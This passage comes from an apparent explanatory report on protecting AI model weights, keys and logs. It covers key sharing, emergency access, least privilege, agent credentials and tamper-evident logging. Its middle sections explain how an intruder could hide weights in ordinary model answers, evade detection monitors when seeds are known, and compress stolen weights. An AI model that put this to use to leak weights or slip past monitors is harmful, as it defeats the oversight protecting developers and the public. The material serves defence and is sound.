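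Adding key holders for convenience, without raising the number needed to use the key, can make theft more likely. NIST's 2018 draft of *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* warned that more shares give attackers more targets, and that a scheme with a low threshold may be easier to attack than an undivided key. On the same illustrative odds, the chance of theft is 4.4% for a 2-of-7 quorum, 5.7% for 2-of-8 and 8.6% for 2-of-10.

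Stolen shares also accumulate. If a thief keeps every share and nobody notices the thefts, a 3-of-5 quorum whose shares never change has a 32% chance of being compromised within ten years. Replacing the shares every year cuts that to about 1.2%. This takes little work, although the holders have to take part.

Common causes affect quorums as much as they affect separate keys. If 2 percentage points of each share's 5% chance of theft come from a shared cause, such as a password manager that all five holders use, the chance that a thief gets at least three of the five shares rises from 0.12% to about 2.0%. A 2-of-3 quorum with independent holders would be safer. Common causes also affect availability, since five holders at the same company retreat are not much more likely to be reachable than one.

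### Using a key without putting it back together

Shamir imagined a device that rebuilds a company's signing key from three executives' cards, signs a cheque and then destroys the key. The device holds no secret between uses, but it holds the entire key while signing. An attacker who had tampered with the device could keep a copy of the key and later sign without the executives.

Threshold cryptography divides a key into shares held by several parties. According to NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, the parties use their shares to perform an operation without reassembling the key, so no single operator is a critical point of failure.

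A small example with RSA, a widely used public-key method, shows how this is possible. RSA decrypts a number by raising it to a secret power. Suppose the secret power is 7, the arithmetic is modulo 33, and the encrypted message is 8. Someone with the whole key calculates 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33, so the message is 2.

The secret 7 can also be split into 3 and 4, with one part given to each of two holders. One calculates 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The other calculates 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves 4. They send in these remainders and keep their parts of the key. Multiplying the remainders gives 17 × 4 = 68, which leaves 2, the same message as before. This works because multiplying powers of a number adds the exponents. Real systems choose the parts at random from a huge range so that neither reveals the total, and more elaborate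 versions let any k of n holders decrypt the message together.

AES, the cipher that many systems use for stored data, lacks this property, so the holders of the key shares have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit methods for both RSA and AES. It also asked for ways to generate a key in shares from the start, so that nobody has to see the whole key in order to split it.

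NIST's document on threshold cryptography is a call for submissions and doesn't set a standard. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on proposed methods between 30 September and 13 October 2026. A developer that wants to use threshold cryptography now therefore has to judge the available products without a finished NIST standard. Simple secret sharing is more settled, and according to the NIST draft, international standards already cover several parts of it.

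Servers, rather than people, can hold the shares of a key, so that a server restart at night doesn't require waking anyone. A developer could divide a wrapping key among three key servers, with different software and different administrators, and have any two of them unlock the data keys automatically. The developer could still require a quorum of people for rare actions such as changing the policy, restoring a backup or destroying a key.

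According to the NIST draft, in some schemes one corrupted share can't reveal the key but can spoil the result. In the 2-of-3 example, if the third holder submitted 12 instead of 11, the first and third holders would calculate a key of 2. Verifiable secret sharing adds checks that detect such misuse.

Threshold cryptography doesn't stop an intruder who controls the loading program, because the key servers would answer that program's requests as usual. Dividing the wrapping key among more servers wouldn't help, because the intruder never needs to steal it.

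### Emergency access

An emergency will eventually happen while the usual approvers or the login provider are unavailable. Break-glass access is useful when the keys still exist but nobody can get permission to use them. If the original key is lost, it can be recovered through key escrow, in which another party holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions.

An emergency route can easily become the weakest part of the system. Suppose a 3-of-5 quorum has a 0.12% yearly chance of being compromised, and the developer adds a break-glass credential that opens the same key and has a 1% chance of being stolen. The combined chance is about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Break-glass access sets off an alarm, but the alarm reduces the harm only if someone can respond before the thief finishes. That may be possible if the thief is slowly reading logs, but an alarm can't recover weights that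 have already been copied out.

The alarm also has to work when an intruder controls the system it protects. If the break-glass credential depends on the usual login provider, it will fail in the emergency the developer created it for. A sealed credential in a safe avoids that dependence, but somebody has to test it from time to time and replace it after each use.

Weights, serving systems and logs don't all need the same emergency access. An on-call engineer may have to stop the serving stack within minutes and can do so without decrypting anything, so developers should make emergency shutdown easy. An investigator may need to read logs quickly during an attack, which is a reason to allow time-limited access to the relevant records. It's hard to think of an emergency in which one person needs to read out the weights. If servers can't start because the approval system is down, the emergency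 route can let them load the model without letting anybody export it.

### Keeping a spare key

Officials in the United States and Britain wanted a form of escrow that would guarantee them access to encrypted messages and devices. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that the credentials for such access would become concentrated targets, because an attacker who stole them would get the same access as the police. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable credentials offline or split them among several holders, but the officials' demand for rapid access made both precautions impractical.

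Attackers have used access that was built for official purposes. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties tapped the phones of senior members of the Greek government through a telephone switch's interface for lawful wiretaps.

Managing a spare key is much easier for an AI developer than for a system that must satisfy thousands of police agencies in different countries. The developer has relatively few keys, knows who is asking for them and can wait a day for an answer, so it can divide the spare into shares and keep them offline. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that many companies already escrow the encryption keys of their own devices, and say the difficulty comes from extending escrow worldwide.

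Some of their objections still apply. The escrow holder could have a dishonest employee or poor security, and anyone who obtains a long-lived spare key can read everything it decrypts, including old data. Abelson and colleagues contrast this with forward secrecy, in which the parties to a conversation use temporary keys and delete them afterwards, so that a later theft doesn't expose earlier messages. Developers can't do this with weights, which they need to decrypt repeatedly. For users' conversations, they can do something similar by using a new key for each period and destroying it when the conversations are due for deletion. If they kept a permanent spare for all of those keys, any remaining copies of the conversations could still be decrypted.

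Abelson and colleagues point out that with authenticated encryption, anyone given a spare key to read messages can also forge them. This is another reason to sign the weights with a separate key. The developer should keep no spare of the signing key. If it loses that key, it can create another and sign the model again, whereas a new key can't decrypt old data.

### Irrecoverable keys

RAND recommends an "irrecoverable key policy" at its highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The policy covers every key that matters to encrypting or accessing the weights, and it allows no alternative way to retrieve a key or gain access. If someone loses the password or security key, the data are lost forever. RAND also wants security to come well before availability at this level, so that staff never break a security rule even when the system is down.

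Having no recovery procedure for lost keys is harsh, but it blocks a method that attackers like to use. An attacker who can't steal a key may be able to pose as its owner and persuade a help desk that he has lost it. Under this policy, the help desk can't give him access, even if staff believe him.

The cost depends on how the developer holds the key. Suppose that losing a model means paying the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 all over again. If a single holder has a 1% yearly chance of permanently losing the key, the developer would lose an average of $780,000 a year. With a 3-of-5 quorum, the average would be less than $1,000. These figures ignore lost business and the possibility that all five holders lose their shares together, for example in a fire at the office where they all keep them. Still, a quorum makes an irrecoverable key much less risky. It also seems compatible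 with the policy, since getting any three of the five holders together is the normal way in, and there is no other.

The developer can also keep several copies of the model under different keys. RAND allows more than one protected site to hold the weights, so the developer could lose the key at one site and still have the model. But each extra copy gives a thief another target. Shamir described the same trade-off for copies of a key.

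For a developer that faces ordinary criminals, a spare key split into shares that are kept offline is probably the better choice, because the developer's own mistakes are more likely to cause a disaster than a state that can corrupt several holders at once. If a model would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, losing it forever may be better than creating another way to steal it. RAND's policy covers keys to the weights, and extending it to audit logs would be unwise. A lost record of who copied the model can't be recreated, whereas lost weights can be replaced by retraining, and an intruder who destroyed the only key to the logs would make that evidence unreadable.

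## Least privilege for people, programs and AI agents

A person with standing access can use it at any time, even when their work doesn't require it. Suppose an engineer works on a serving machine for four hours a month. With standing access, a thief who steals the engineer's credential can use it in any of the month's 730 hours. If access is limited to those four hours, a thief who tries the credential at a random moment has about a 0.5% chance of getting in. A patient thief will wait for the next session, so the developer also has to limit what anyone can do during one.

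### A request for temporary access

Anthropic argued in 2023 that every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models should need a second person's approval, and that even small AI labs could manage this. RAND rules out persistent access to the weights from the third of its five security levels upwards. Neither describes a whole procedure, but one that meets both sets of requirements could work like this for an engineer who has to find out why a server keeps crashing:

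1. The engineer files a request that names the machine, the actions needed (reading crash reports and restarting the service), the reason and the time required, say one hour.
2. The engineer confirms the request with a hardware security key. RAND wants people to use the key again for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about 60 seconds have passed since they last used it.
3. A coworker checks the reason against something the engineer didn't write, such as the crash alert, and approves. For the most sensitive actions, security staff also review the request, which RAND accepts may cause a long delay.
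4. The access system issues a credential that works on that machine, for those actions, for one hour.
5. The system records the session in a store that the engineer can't edit, and security staff check a sample of sessions by hand.
6. After an hour the credential expires and the system closes any open connection. Some systems check permission only when a connection opens, in which case an engineer could stay logged in all week.

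The second approver is useful only if they read the request. Someone who gets thirty requests a day will soon approve them out of habit, so it's better to let software approve harmless ones, such as requests to view performance figures, and save people's attention for the rest. A recording helps only after the event, so an engineer fixing a crash shouldn't be able to read the weights at all.

### How a program proves what it is

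*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites surveys by CyberArk, a security company, that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical business. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most organisations give programs service accounts, with long-lived credentials that developers write into configuration files and nobody reviews. A workload identity avoids this. Under a design called SPIFFE, the program that loads the weights would get one as follows:

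1. The program starts without a password and asks the identity service's helper software, on the same machine, for an identity.
2. The helper checks facts that the program can't choose for itself, such as which machine it is on and which software image it came from. Hardware attestation can supply some of this evidence.
3. If the facts match a registered entry, the service issues a signed document with a name such as "production model loader". The document is valid for minutes.
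4. The program presents the document to the KMS. In the safer versions, it also proves that it holds a matching private key, so that a thief can't use a copy of the document alone.
5. Before the document expires, the program goes through the checks again and gets a new one.

An attacker who copies a program's ten-minute identity document five minutes after it was issued has five minutes left to use it, whereas a password from a two-year-old configuration file may still work. But five minutes is long enough to have the KMS unwrap the data keys, which don't expire. An attacker who controls the program itself can also keep renewing the identity document.

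*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a workload identity shows what is running but not what a user has authorised it to do. This matters little when a program loads weights, because no user requests that. But a program that fetches one customer's conversations should have to show that customer's permission as well as its own identity.

### The path by which code reaches production

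An engineer without permission to read the weights may still be able to change the program that loads them, and the altered program would keep its valid identity. Permission to change this code is therefore as sensitive as permission to read the weights.

RAND recommends that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code, and that nobody be able to bypass this rule, for example through a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. It also recommends that the code that accesses the weights be simple and use as little outside software as possible, because anyone who can alter that software can alter the program.

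Servers run software that a build machine makes from approved source code, so someone who controls the build machine can insert a change after the review. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, two sets of practices that together give each deployed system a chain of custody. The build machine can sign a statement that links the approved source to a fingerprint of the finished software, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. The identity service can then give the name "production model loader" only to software with that fingerprint. RAND also recommends a "gold image", a read-only reference copy that staff frequently compare with what the servers are running.

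The list of accepted fingerprints then becomes a target, because anyone who can edit it can add their own program. Changes to the list need two approvers and a delay, like changes to the code. A delay is awkward during an outage, but a developer can usually fix the outage by going back to an earlier approved version. One person could be allowed to do that immediately, provided the developer has removed versions with known security flaws from the list. Otherwise an attacker could bring an old flaw back.

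### Three ways to use weights without copying them

At RAND's third security level and above, even authorised users can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read the whole file can copy it. They have to use one of three kinds of interface.

The most restrictive interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. The public service takes text and returns tokens (pieces of words). Trusted researchers who train the model further get two more functions. One takes their input and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients for that layer, which are numbers showing how changes there would affect the model's error, and returns the gradients for the input. Reviewers have to consider repeated use, because a researcher could call a function that returns a single weight until they had all the weights. RAND also warns against letting researchers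 define their own loss, the score that measures the model's error, because they could define it in a way that reveals the weights.

The second interface lets researchers run any code on a secure server but caps how much data can leave it. RAND suggests keeping the total below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. It gives 400 KB an hour as a possible limit for a server, and a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. RAND estimates that people can read at most about 100 bits per second, or 45 KB an hour, so 400 KB an hour is plenty for someone reading results on a screen.

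The third is an isolated room where researchers have full access on machines with no outside connection. Guards or searches keep storage devices from going in or out. This relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to expand.

Setting up a new data centre requires a full copy of the model weights. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

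### Checking the output caps

A cap of 400 KB an hour allows about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model, which is well within the 1% example. The monthly quotas exceed that limit, because a single researcher who uses the full quota each month takes out 12 GB a year, and 1% would allow only 10 GB for everyone together. Fifty researchers could take out 600 GB a year.

A thief could also steal a compressed copy of the weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, so a usable copy of a 1 TB model may take up only 250 GB. RAND advises basing limits on the 4-bit size with a large margin, treating the weights as a tenth of their actual size or less. One reason for the margin is that many models are mixtures of experts, which use different parts of the network for different inputs, and a quarter of such a model might give a thief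 dangerous capabilities.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a tenth may be too generous. A thief can accept much rougher compression than a company that has to run the compressed model quickly, and then repair the model with further training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the nearest entry in a short list of typical values, did the same for the remaining errors, then retrained the model. A model with 1.5 billion weights shrank to 1.15 bits per weight, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

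They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights could shrink 160-fold, but that is much less certain because they based it on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't repair and test a model at that size.

| Output in one year | Share of full 1 TB | Share of 4-bit copy (250 GB) | Share of 16-fold compressed copy (62.5 GB) |
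|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour: 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month: 12 GB | 1.2% | 4.8% | 19% |
| Fifty researchers: 600 GB | 60% | 240% | 960% |

With 16-fold compression, a thief who controlled all fifty accounts could steal the model in little more than a month. Controlling them all would normally require a common-cause failure, such as a break-in at the login provider they share. A single limit for the whole group would prevent the theft. Limiting the group to 1% of the compressed model's 62.5 GB each year would allow 625 MB in total, or about 1 MB a month for each researcher. That is enough for around 170,000 words of text, but few charts and very little raw data. RAND doubts that 1% of a model would be of any real use to a thief, so a developer could reasonably choose a looser limit, but it should calculate the limit for all the accounts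 together.

### What tight access costs researchers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Concern about these harms is reasonable. RAND admits that much existing software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of the three interfaces. A developer that adopted the interfaces would have to rewrite those tools or send their users to the isolated room.

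RAND replies that narrow interfaces ease the trade-off, and even the dispute over how many people should have access, because researchers can do a lot without being able to copy anything. A researcher who waits ten minutes for approval six times a day loses five hours a week. On a capped server, which limits only what leaves it, the researcher could get one approval each morning, then run any code they like, and would wait less than an hour a week. Anthropic also says there are creative ways to limit the effect on productivity.

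Neither gives measurements, and the benefits would be uneven. Reviewed functions suit routine work well. Researchers doing new work are more likely to need a function that nobody has reviewed yet, or more output than the cap allows, so the restrictions would hinder them most.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Output caps are harder to apply to a public service. For its fourth level, RAND recommends hardware that limits the total data leaving a protected site, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 137 MB a day. If a typical user gets ten pages of text a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, or about 30 KB, the site could serve only about 4,600 people. RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to normal use.

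Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that text generally compresses better than weights, so a developer could compress answers before sending them and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. It also describes a design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which writes the full reply to the user.

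Without a tight limit, an intruder who controls a serving machine can hide the weights in normal-looking answers. Several words often fit equally well at a given point in a sentence, and the intruder can use the choice between them to send data to an accomplice with an ordinary account.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against weight exfiltration. A model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the software should have picked. The developer therefore logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server with a trusted copy of the model re-runs a random sample. Security staff investigate if the answers differ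 too much. Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because the server can process the whole answer at once.

The match is never perfect because rounding errors vary with how busy the chips are. Even an uncompromised server sometimes picks a different token when two are almost tied, and an intruder can hide data among these differences. Rinberg and colleagues tested their detector on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being noticed. At that rate, stealing a full 1 TB model that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, but a 4-bit copy would take 50 days and a 16-fold compressed copy less than two weeks. The paper also gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below one in a hundred in one place and one in ten thousand in another, which would make a large difference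 to the number of alarms people have to investigate.

The method depends on an honest checking server, a log that the intruder can't alter and a sample that the intruder can't predict. It doesn't cover other ways of sending data out, such as encoding it in the timing of answers.

A patient intruder might leave too little evidence in any one answer to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up the evidence across answers. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.) The monitor's score starts at 1, rises when answers contain more suspicious differences than honest traffic normally would, and sets off an alarm at 200. The monitor is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long it runs, provided that the traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate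 it.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught every intruder who didn't know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. The researchers also tried the earlier detector with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed all of these attacks and raised a false alarm on every stream of honest answers. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified that alarm rule, so the result covers only one way to use their detector.

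Intruders who knew the seeds did much better, because they could choose to hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. On one model, 250 answers were never enough for the monitor to catch an intruder sending 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 250 GB copy would take about 66 trillion tokens, or nearly nine months of all the traffic in the example above. But sending a 32-byte data key takes only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. A thief who already has the encrypted weights can then decrypt whatever that key protects, which is another reason to erase data keys promptly.

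### Agents that hold credentials

An AI agent is a program, so it can have a workload identity. But unlike an ordinary program, which follows its code, an agent decides what to do from the text it reads, some of which an attacker may have written. Its behaviour is also an unreliable way to confirm its identity because, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the same prompt can lead to quite different actions on different occasions.

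*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving each agent an identity separate from those of its user, the model it runs on and any agent that started it. The audit log can then distinguish a person's actions from those of their agent. The agent should also hold a delegation instead of standing permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a delegation that names the person the agent acts for, the task, the tools and kinds of action allowed, where the agent may send data, its budget and when the permission ends.

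Suppose an engineer who can deploy serving code, read crash reports and approve colleagues' requests asks an agent to find out why the service is slow. The agent needs to read performance figures for an hour or two and propose a code change. It doesn't need the engineer's other permissions, especially the power to approve requests. With that power, the agent could act as the second approver alongside the engineer, and a thief who took over the engineer's account would control both. If the agent starts a helper to search the figures, the helper should only get permission to read them.

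Some designs enforce least privilege with credentials that a holder can restrict further but can't widen. Others keep service credentials away from agents altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an intermediary program that stores the credentials, checks each request against the permissions delegated to the agent and carries out the action itself. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing all the information it holds gets no reusable service credentials. The attacker can still trick the agent into misusing its permitted actions, so the task has to be narrow as well.

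Revoking access is more complicated when agents pass permissions to one another. If an employee leaves, the developer should cancel every permission that came from that employee, but several people may use the same agent. One design in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* keeps a shared agent working as long as at least one independent authorisation is valid. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a single agent that nobody can verify undermines the checks on every agent after it in the chain. That review found only two papers on how coding agents should get their credentials, so a developer adopting these ideas now would be relying on little-tested designs.

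### Outside evaluators

Developers ask outside organisations to test whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers may miss such capabilities, and would find more if they could also see the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) or train it further. Evaluators are also often short of time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

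RAND says no third-party service should have access to the weights from its third security level upwards. Every evaluator adds staff, laptops and credentials that the developer doesn't control. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to list seven categories of risk, including stolen credentials and persistent access. They recommend limiting how long access lasts and matching the safeguards to the kind of access. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

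An evaluator can study a model's activations or train it through an interface without receiving the weights, so the two positions are closer than they look. Charnock and colleagues favour this approach, along with audit trails and temporary accounts that are disabled automatically. Hurel and colleagues define "white-box access" as including the weights, while Charnock and colleagues use the term for access to activations, gradients and further training, so a contract that promises white-box access without defining it could mean either.

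RAND would allow a narrow interface that returns the model's scores for possible next tokens, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use these scores to work out a model's size and architecture. RAND suggests adding a little noise to the scores at its fourth security level.

Activations are also large. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers in each, the activations for a single token take up 2 MB, and a cap of 400 KB an hour would make an evaluator wait five hours for them. Evaluators would therefore have to run their analysis on the developer's secure server and take away only the results. The developer could then see their tests, which evaluators may want to keep secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Secure hardware could keep the tests and the weights private, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient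 at large computations first. Until then, an evaluator who needs deep access will usually have to trust the developer with the tests.

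## Who may read, alter or delete the logs

Many access controls depend on records that somebody has to trust later. The main danger with conversation logs is that the wrong person reads them, while for audit logs it is that someone changes or deletes them.

A developer should keep conversation text out of the audit log. An audit entry can record that an investigator opened conversation 4471 without copying the text. If it includes the text, everyone who checks the audit log can read users' conversations. The audit log, which nobody is supposed to alter, would also hold a second copy of text the developer may have promised to delete.

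### An open log database

In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). Wiz says it took minutes to find. The database held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems in readable text. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz got in touch.

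Visitors also had full control over the database, so they could have changed or deleted entries as well as read them. Wiz adds that an attacker might have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it. Wiz didn't test this because it limited itself to listing what was there.

DeepSeek could have kept the API keys out of the log. Anyone who can read a customer's key in a log can use it to act as that customer. A log has to show which key a customer used, but a short fingerprint calculated from the key is enough for that. Encrypting the disk wouldn't have protected the log, since a database normally decrypts its contents for anyone who has access to it.

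### Who runs the log

An administrator who can read the weights and also manages the log of who reads them can copy the weights and then delete the entry. To prevent this, the serving machines can send each entry immediately to a separate system with its own administrators. An intruder who takes over a serving machine can then stop it from sending new entries but can't reach those already sent.

The log's administrators also do things that need recording, such as shortening the time before the system deletes old entries. If the only record of this is in the log they run, they could erase it. Another team, such as internal audit, can keep a separate record of these actions, so that someone who wants to hide a theft needs help from both teams. A small company may not have enough staff for this, but it could pay an outside firm to keep that record.

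The encryption keys for logs and weights also need different administrators. Anyone who controlled both could unlock the weights and then destroy the log key, which would make the evidence unreadable without altering or deleting any log entries. After a theft, the developer will want to suspend the weights administrator immediately, just when investigators most need to read the logs. If the same person manages the log keys, the suspension could lock the investigators out.

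One way to divide the permissions is:

| Person or program | Conversation logs | Audit logs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Adds entries | Adds entries |
| Abuse investigators | Read approved accounts for a limited time | No access |
| Security investigators | Read only with separate approval | Read |
| Log administrators | Manage storage, but can't decrypt | Manage storage, but can't decrypt or delete early |
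| Weights administrators | No access | No access |
| Deletion program | Deletes what is due, unless a court order or investigation requires keeping it | Deletes only after a fixed period of years |

### Making changes visible

Log administrators can take bribes or lose their credentials, so a developer also wants any change to the logs to leave evidence. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number, typically 32 bytes long, called a hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash or to work back from a hash to the input.

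In a hash chain, the system calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. A toy version multiplies the previous number by 7, adds the entry, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 1, the entries 12, 40 and 5 give 19, 72 and 4. If an intruder changes the 40 to 41, the last two numbers become 73 and 11, and anyone who wrote down the final 4 can see that something has changed. With arithmetic this simple, the intruder could also change the third entry to 99 to make the final number 4 again. A real hash function makes it infeasible to find a replacement entry that does this.

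An intruder who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so that the false chain is consistent. The chain therefore protects only the entries made before somebody else saved a hash where the intruder can't reach it. If the system sends its latest hash to an outside party every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

The system can protect most of that hour with keys that it replaces as it goes:

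1. The log system and a separate checking team start with the same secret key. The team keeps its copy offline.
2. The system uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the first entry. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
3. It hashes the key to make the next key, and erases the old one.
4. It repeats this for every entry. The checking team can calculate all the keys from the first one, and so check every code.

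An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001. They can forge everything from then on, but they can't reverse the hash to find earlier keys, so the entries that recorded the break-in are safe from forgery. If the system replaced its key only once an hour, on the hour, someone who broke in at 2:50 could rewrite everything since 2:00, probably including the record of the break-in. The system also has to erase old keys properly, which is harder than it sounds. Since the checking team could forge any entry, its members should have no permission to write to the log.

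An intruder might instead cut off the last ten entries. If logging continues, the next entry's code will come from a key ten steps too late, and the checking team will notice. If the intruder also stops the logging, the shortened log will pass every check. The system can guard against this by writing an entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, so that a missing entry sets off an alarm.

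### Checking one entry among a billion

With a simple hash chain, an auditor who wants to check an early entry has to work through all the later ones. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The system hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left.

Suppose a log has eight entries and the auditor has saved the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4. Combining that with the second hash gives the hash for entries 1 to 4, and combining that with the third gives the root. If the result matches the saved root, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it.

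Doubling the number of log entries adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is about 2^30, so a proof for a billion entries contains about 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that new entries were added without altering or deleting old ones. If the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, the developer can later supply the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines that hash with the old root, which should give the new root. If anyone had altered the first four entries, the roots wouldn't match. A dishonest developer could keep two versions of the log and show two auditors different roots, so auditors should compare the roots they receive.

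Auditors can do all this without seeing the other entries. Hashes of short, predictable entries leak a little information, because someone can hash likely guesses and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents that. It also lets a developer delete a conversation without breaking the record, because the audit log holds only a hash of the conversation combined with its random number. Once the developer has deleted the conversation and the number, the hash still shows that a conversation existed, but nobody can use it to find out or confirm what the user wrote.

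### Events that nobody logged

None of these methods can reveal an event that the system never recorded. An intruder who changes the program that writes the log can make it skip certain actions, and the hash chain will still be complete and valid. The intruder can also make the program write false entries, which the system will hash in the same way as true ones.

The best defense against log tampering is to compare records from systems that don't depend on each other. If the KMS recorded 41 releases of the data keys and the serving stack recorded only 40 starts, someone should look for the missing start. Network equipment can also measure how much data left the building without relying on the servers' logs. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to falsify several records consistently, including some held by other teams or companies.

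Tamper evidence can't restore a deleted entry, so the developer also needs a second copy, preferably in storage that blocks all deletions until a set date. Such storage suits audit logs but not conversations, which the developer may have to delete before then.

### Letting staff read conversations

Some people have to read users' conversations. For example, software may flag a user who seems to be asking for help with malware, and a person then has to judge whether that user is a criminal or a student.

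Anthropic says that, by default, its employees can't read conversations in its consumer products. They may do so if a user agrees to share data when giving feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team may see conversations they need to review to enforce its usage policy. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, when users allow it to train on their chats, the company removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, before any review, and gives access to a small number of people involved in training. Removing that link doesn't remove a name that the user typed into the chat, but Anthropic says it will also use tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

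Software can enforce limits like these. An investigator requesting an account's conversations could enter the number of the abuse alert as the reason, and the software could check that the alert concerns that account before showing the conversations from the relevant week. A reviewer can later compare the stated reason with the investigator's requests and see, for example, if someone cited an alert about one account and then asked for forty others.

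Encryption can enforce the same limits more strongly. Suppose a developer keeps API logs for 30 days and uses a new key for each customer each day. It never needs more than 31 keys per customer, which take up 992 bytes, or about 1 GB for a million customers. An investigator with permission to read one customer's logs for one week can have the KMS unlock those seven keys and no others. Each day the developer erases the oldest logs by destroying their keys.

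Daily keys work less well for a chat history that a user keeps for years, since the user may want to delete one conversation and keep the others from that day. A separate key for each conversation solves this, and the keys for a billion conversations take up only 32 GB. But neither arrangement stops an intruder who controls a program with permission to use all the keys, such as the one that shows users their own chats.

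### Automated summaries and zero retention

Staff can often answer questions about overall usage without reading individual conversations. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to find general patterns in how people use its products. Clio removes private details, groups the results and sets a minimum group size so that the results don't reveal information about individuals or small groups of customers. Anthropic says that Clio gives its employees no access to the raw conversations.

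The minimum group size also limits what Clio can find. A system that leaves out small groups will probably miss a single user planning an attack. Summaries can help investigators discover that a new kind of fraud is spreading, but an investigator deciding about a particular account still needs the original text. A summarising program also has to read everything it summarises, so the developer should guard its identity and code at least as carefully as any investigator's login.

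Some business customers have the developer keep no logs of their inputs and outputs, so there is nothing for anyone to read. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company never logs either for customers who use its zero-data-retention service. A thief who breaks into the log store finds nothing from these customers, but someone who controls the serving stack can still copy their text as it passes through.

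Zero retention also makes some security checks harder. For example, a developer that uses Rinberg and colleagues' check for weights hidden in answers would have to re-run its sample before discarding the data. Otherwise an intruder could send the weights out through an accomplice's zero-retention account, where the answers would go unchecked.

### How long to keep conversations

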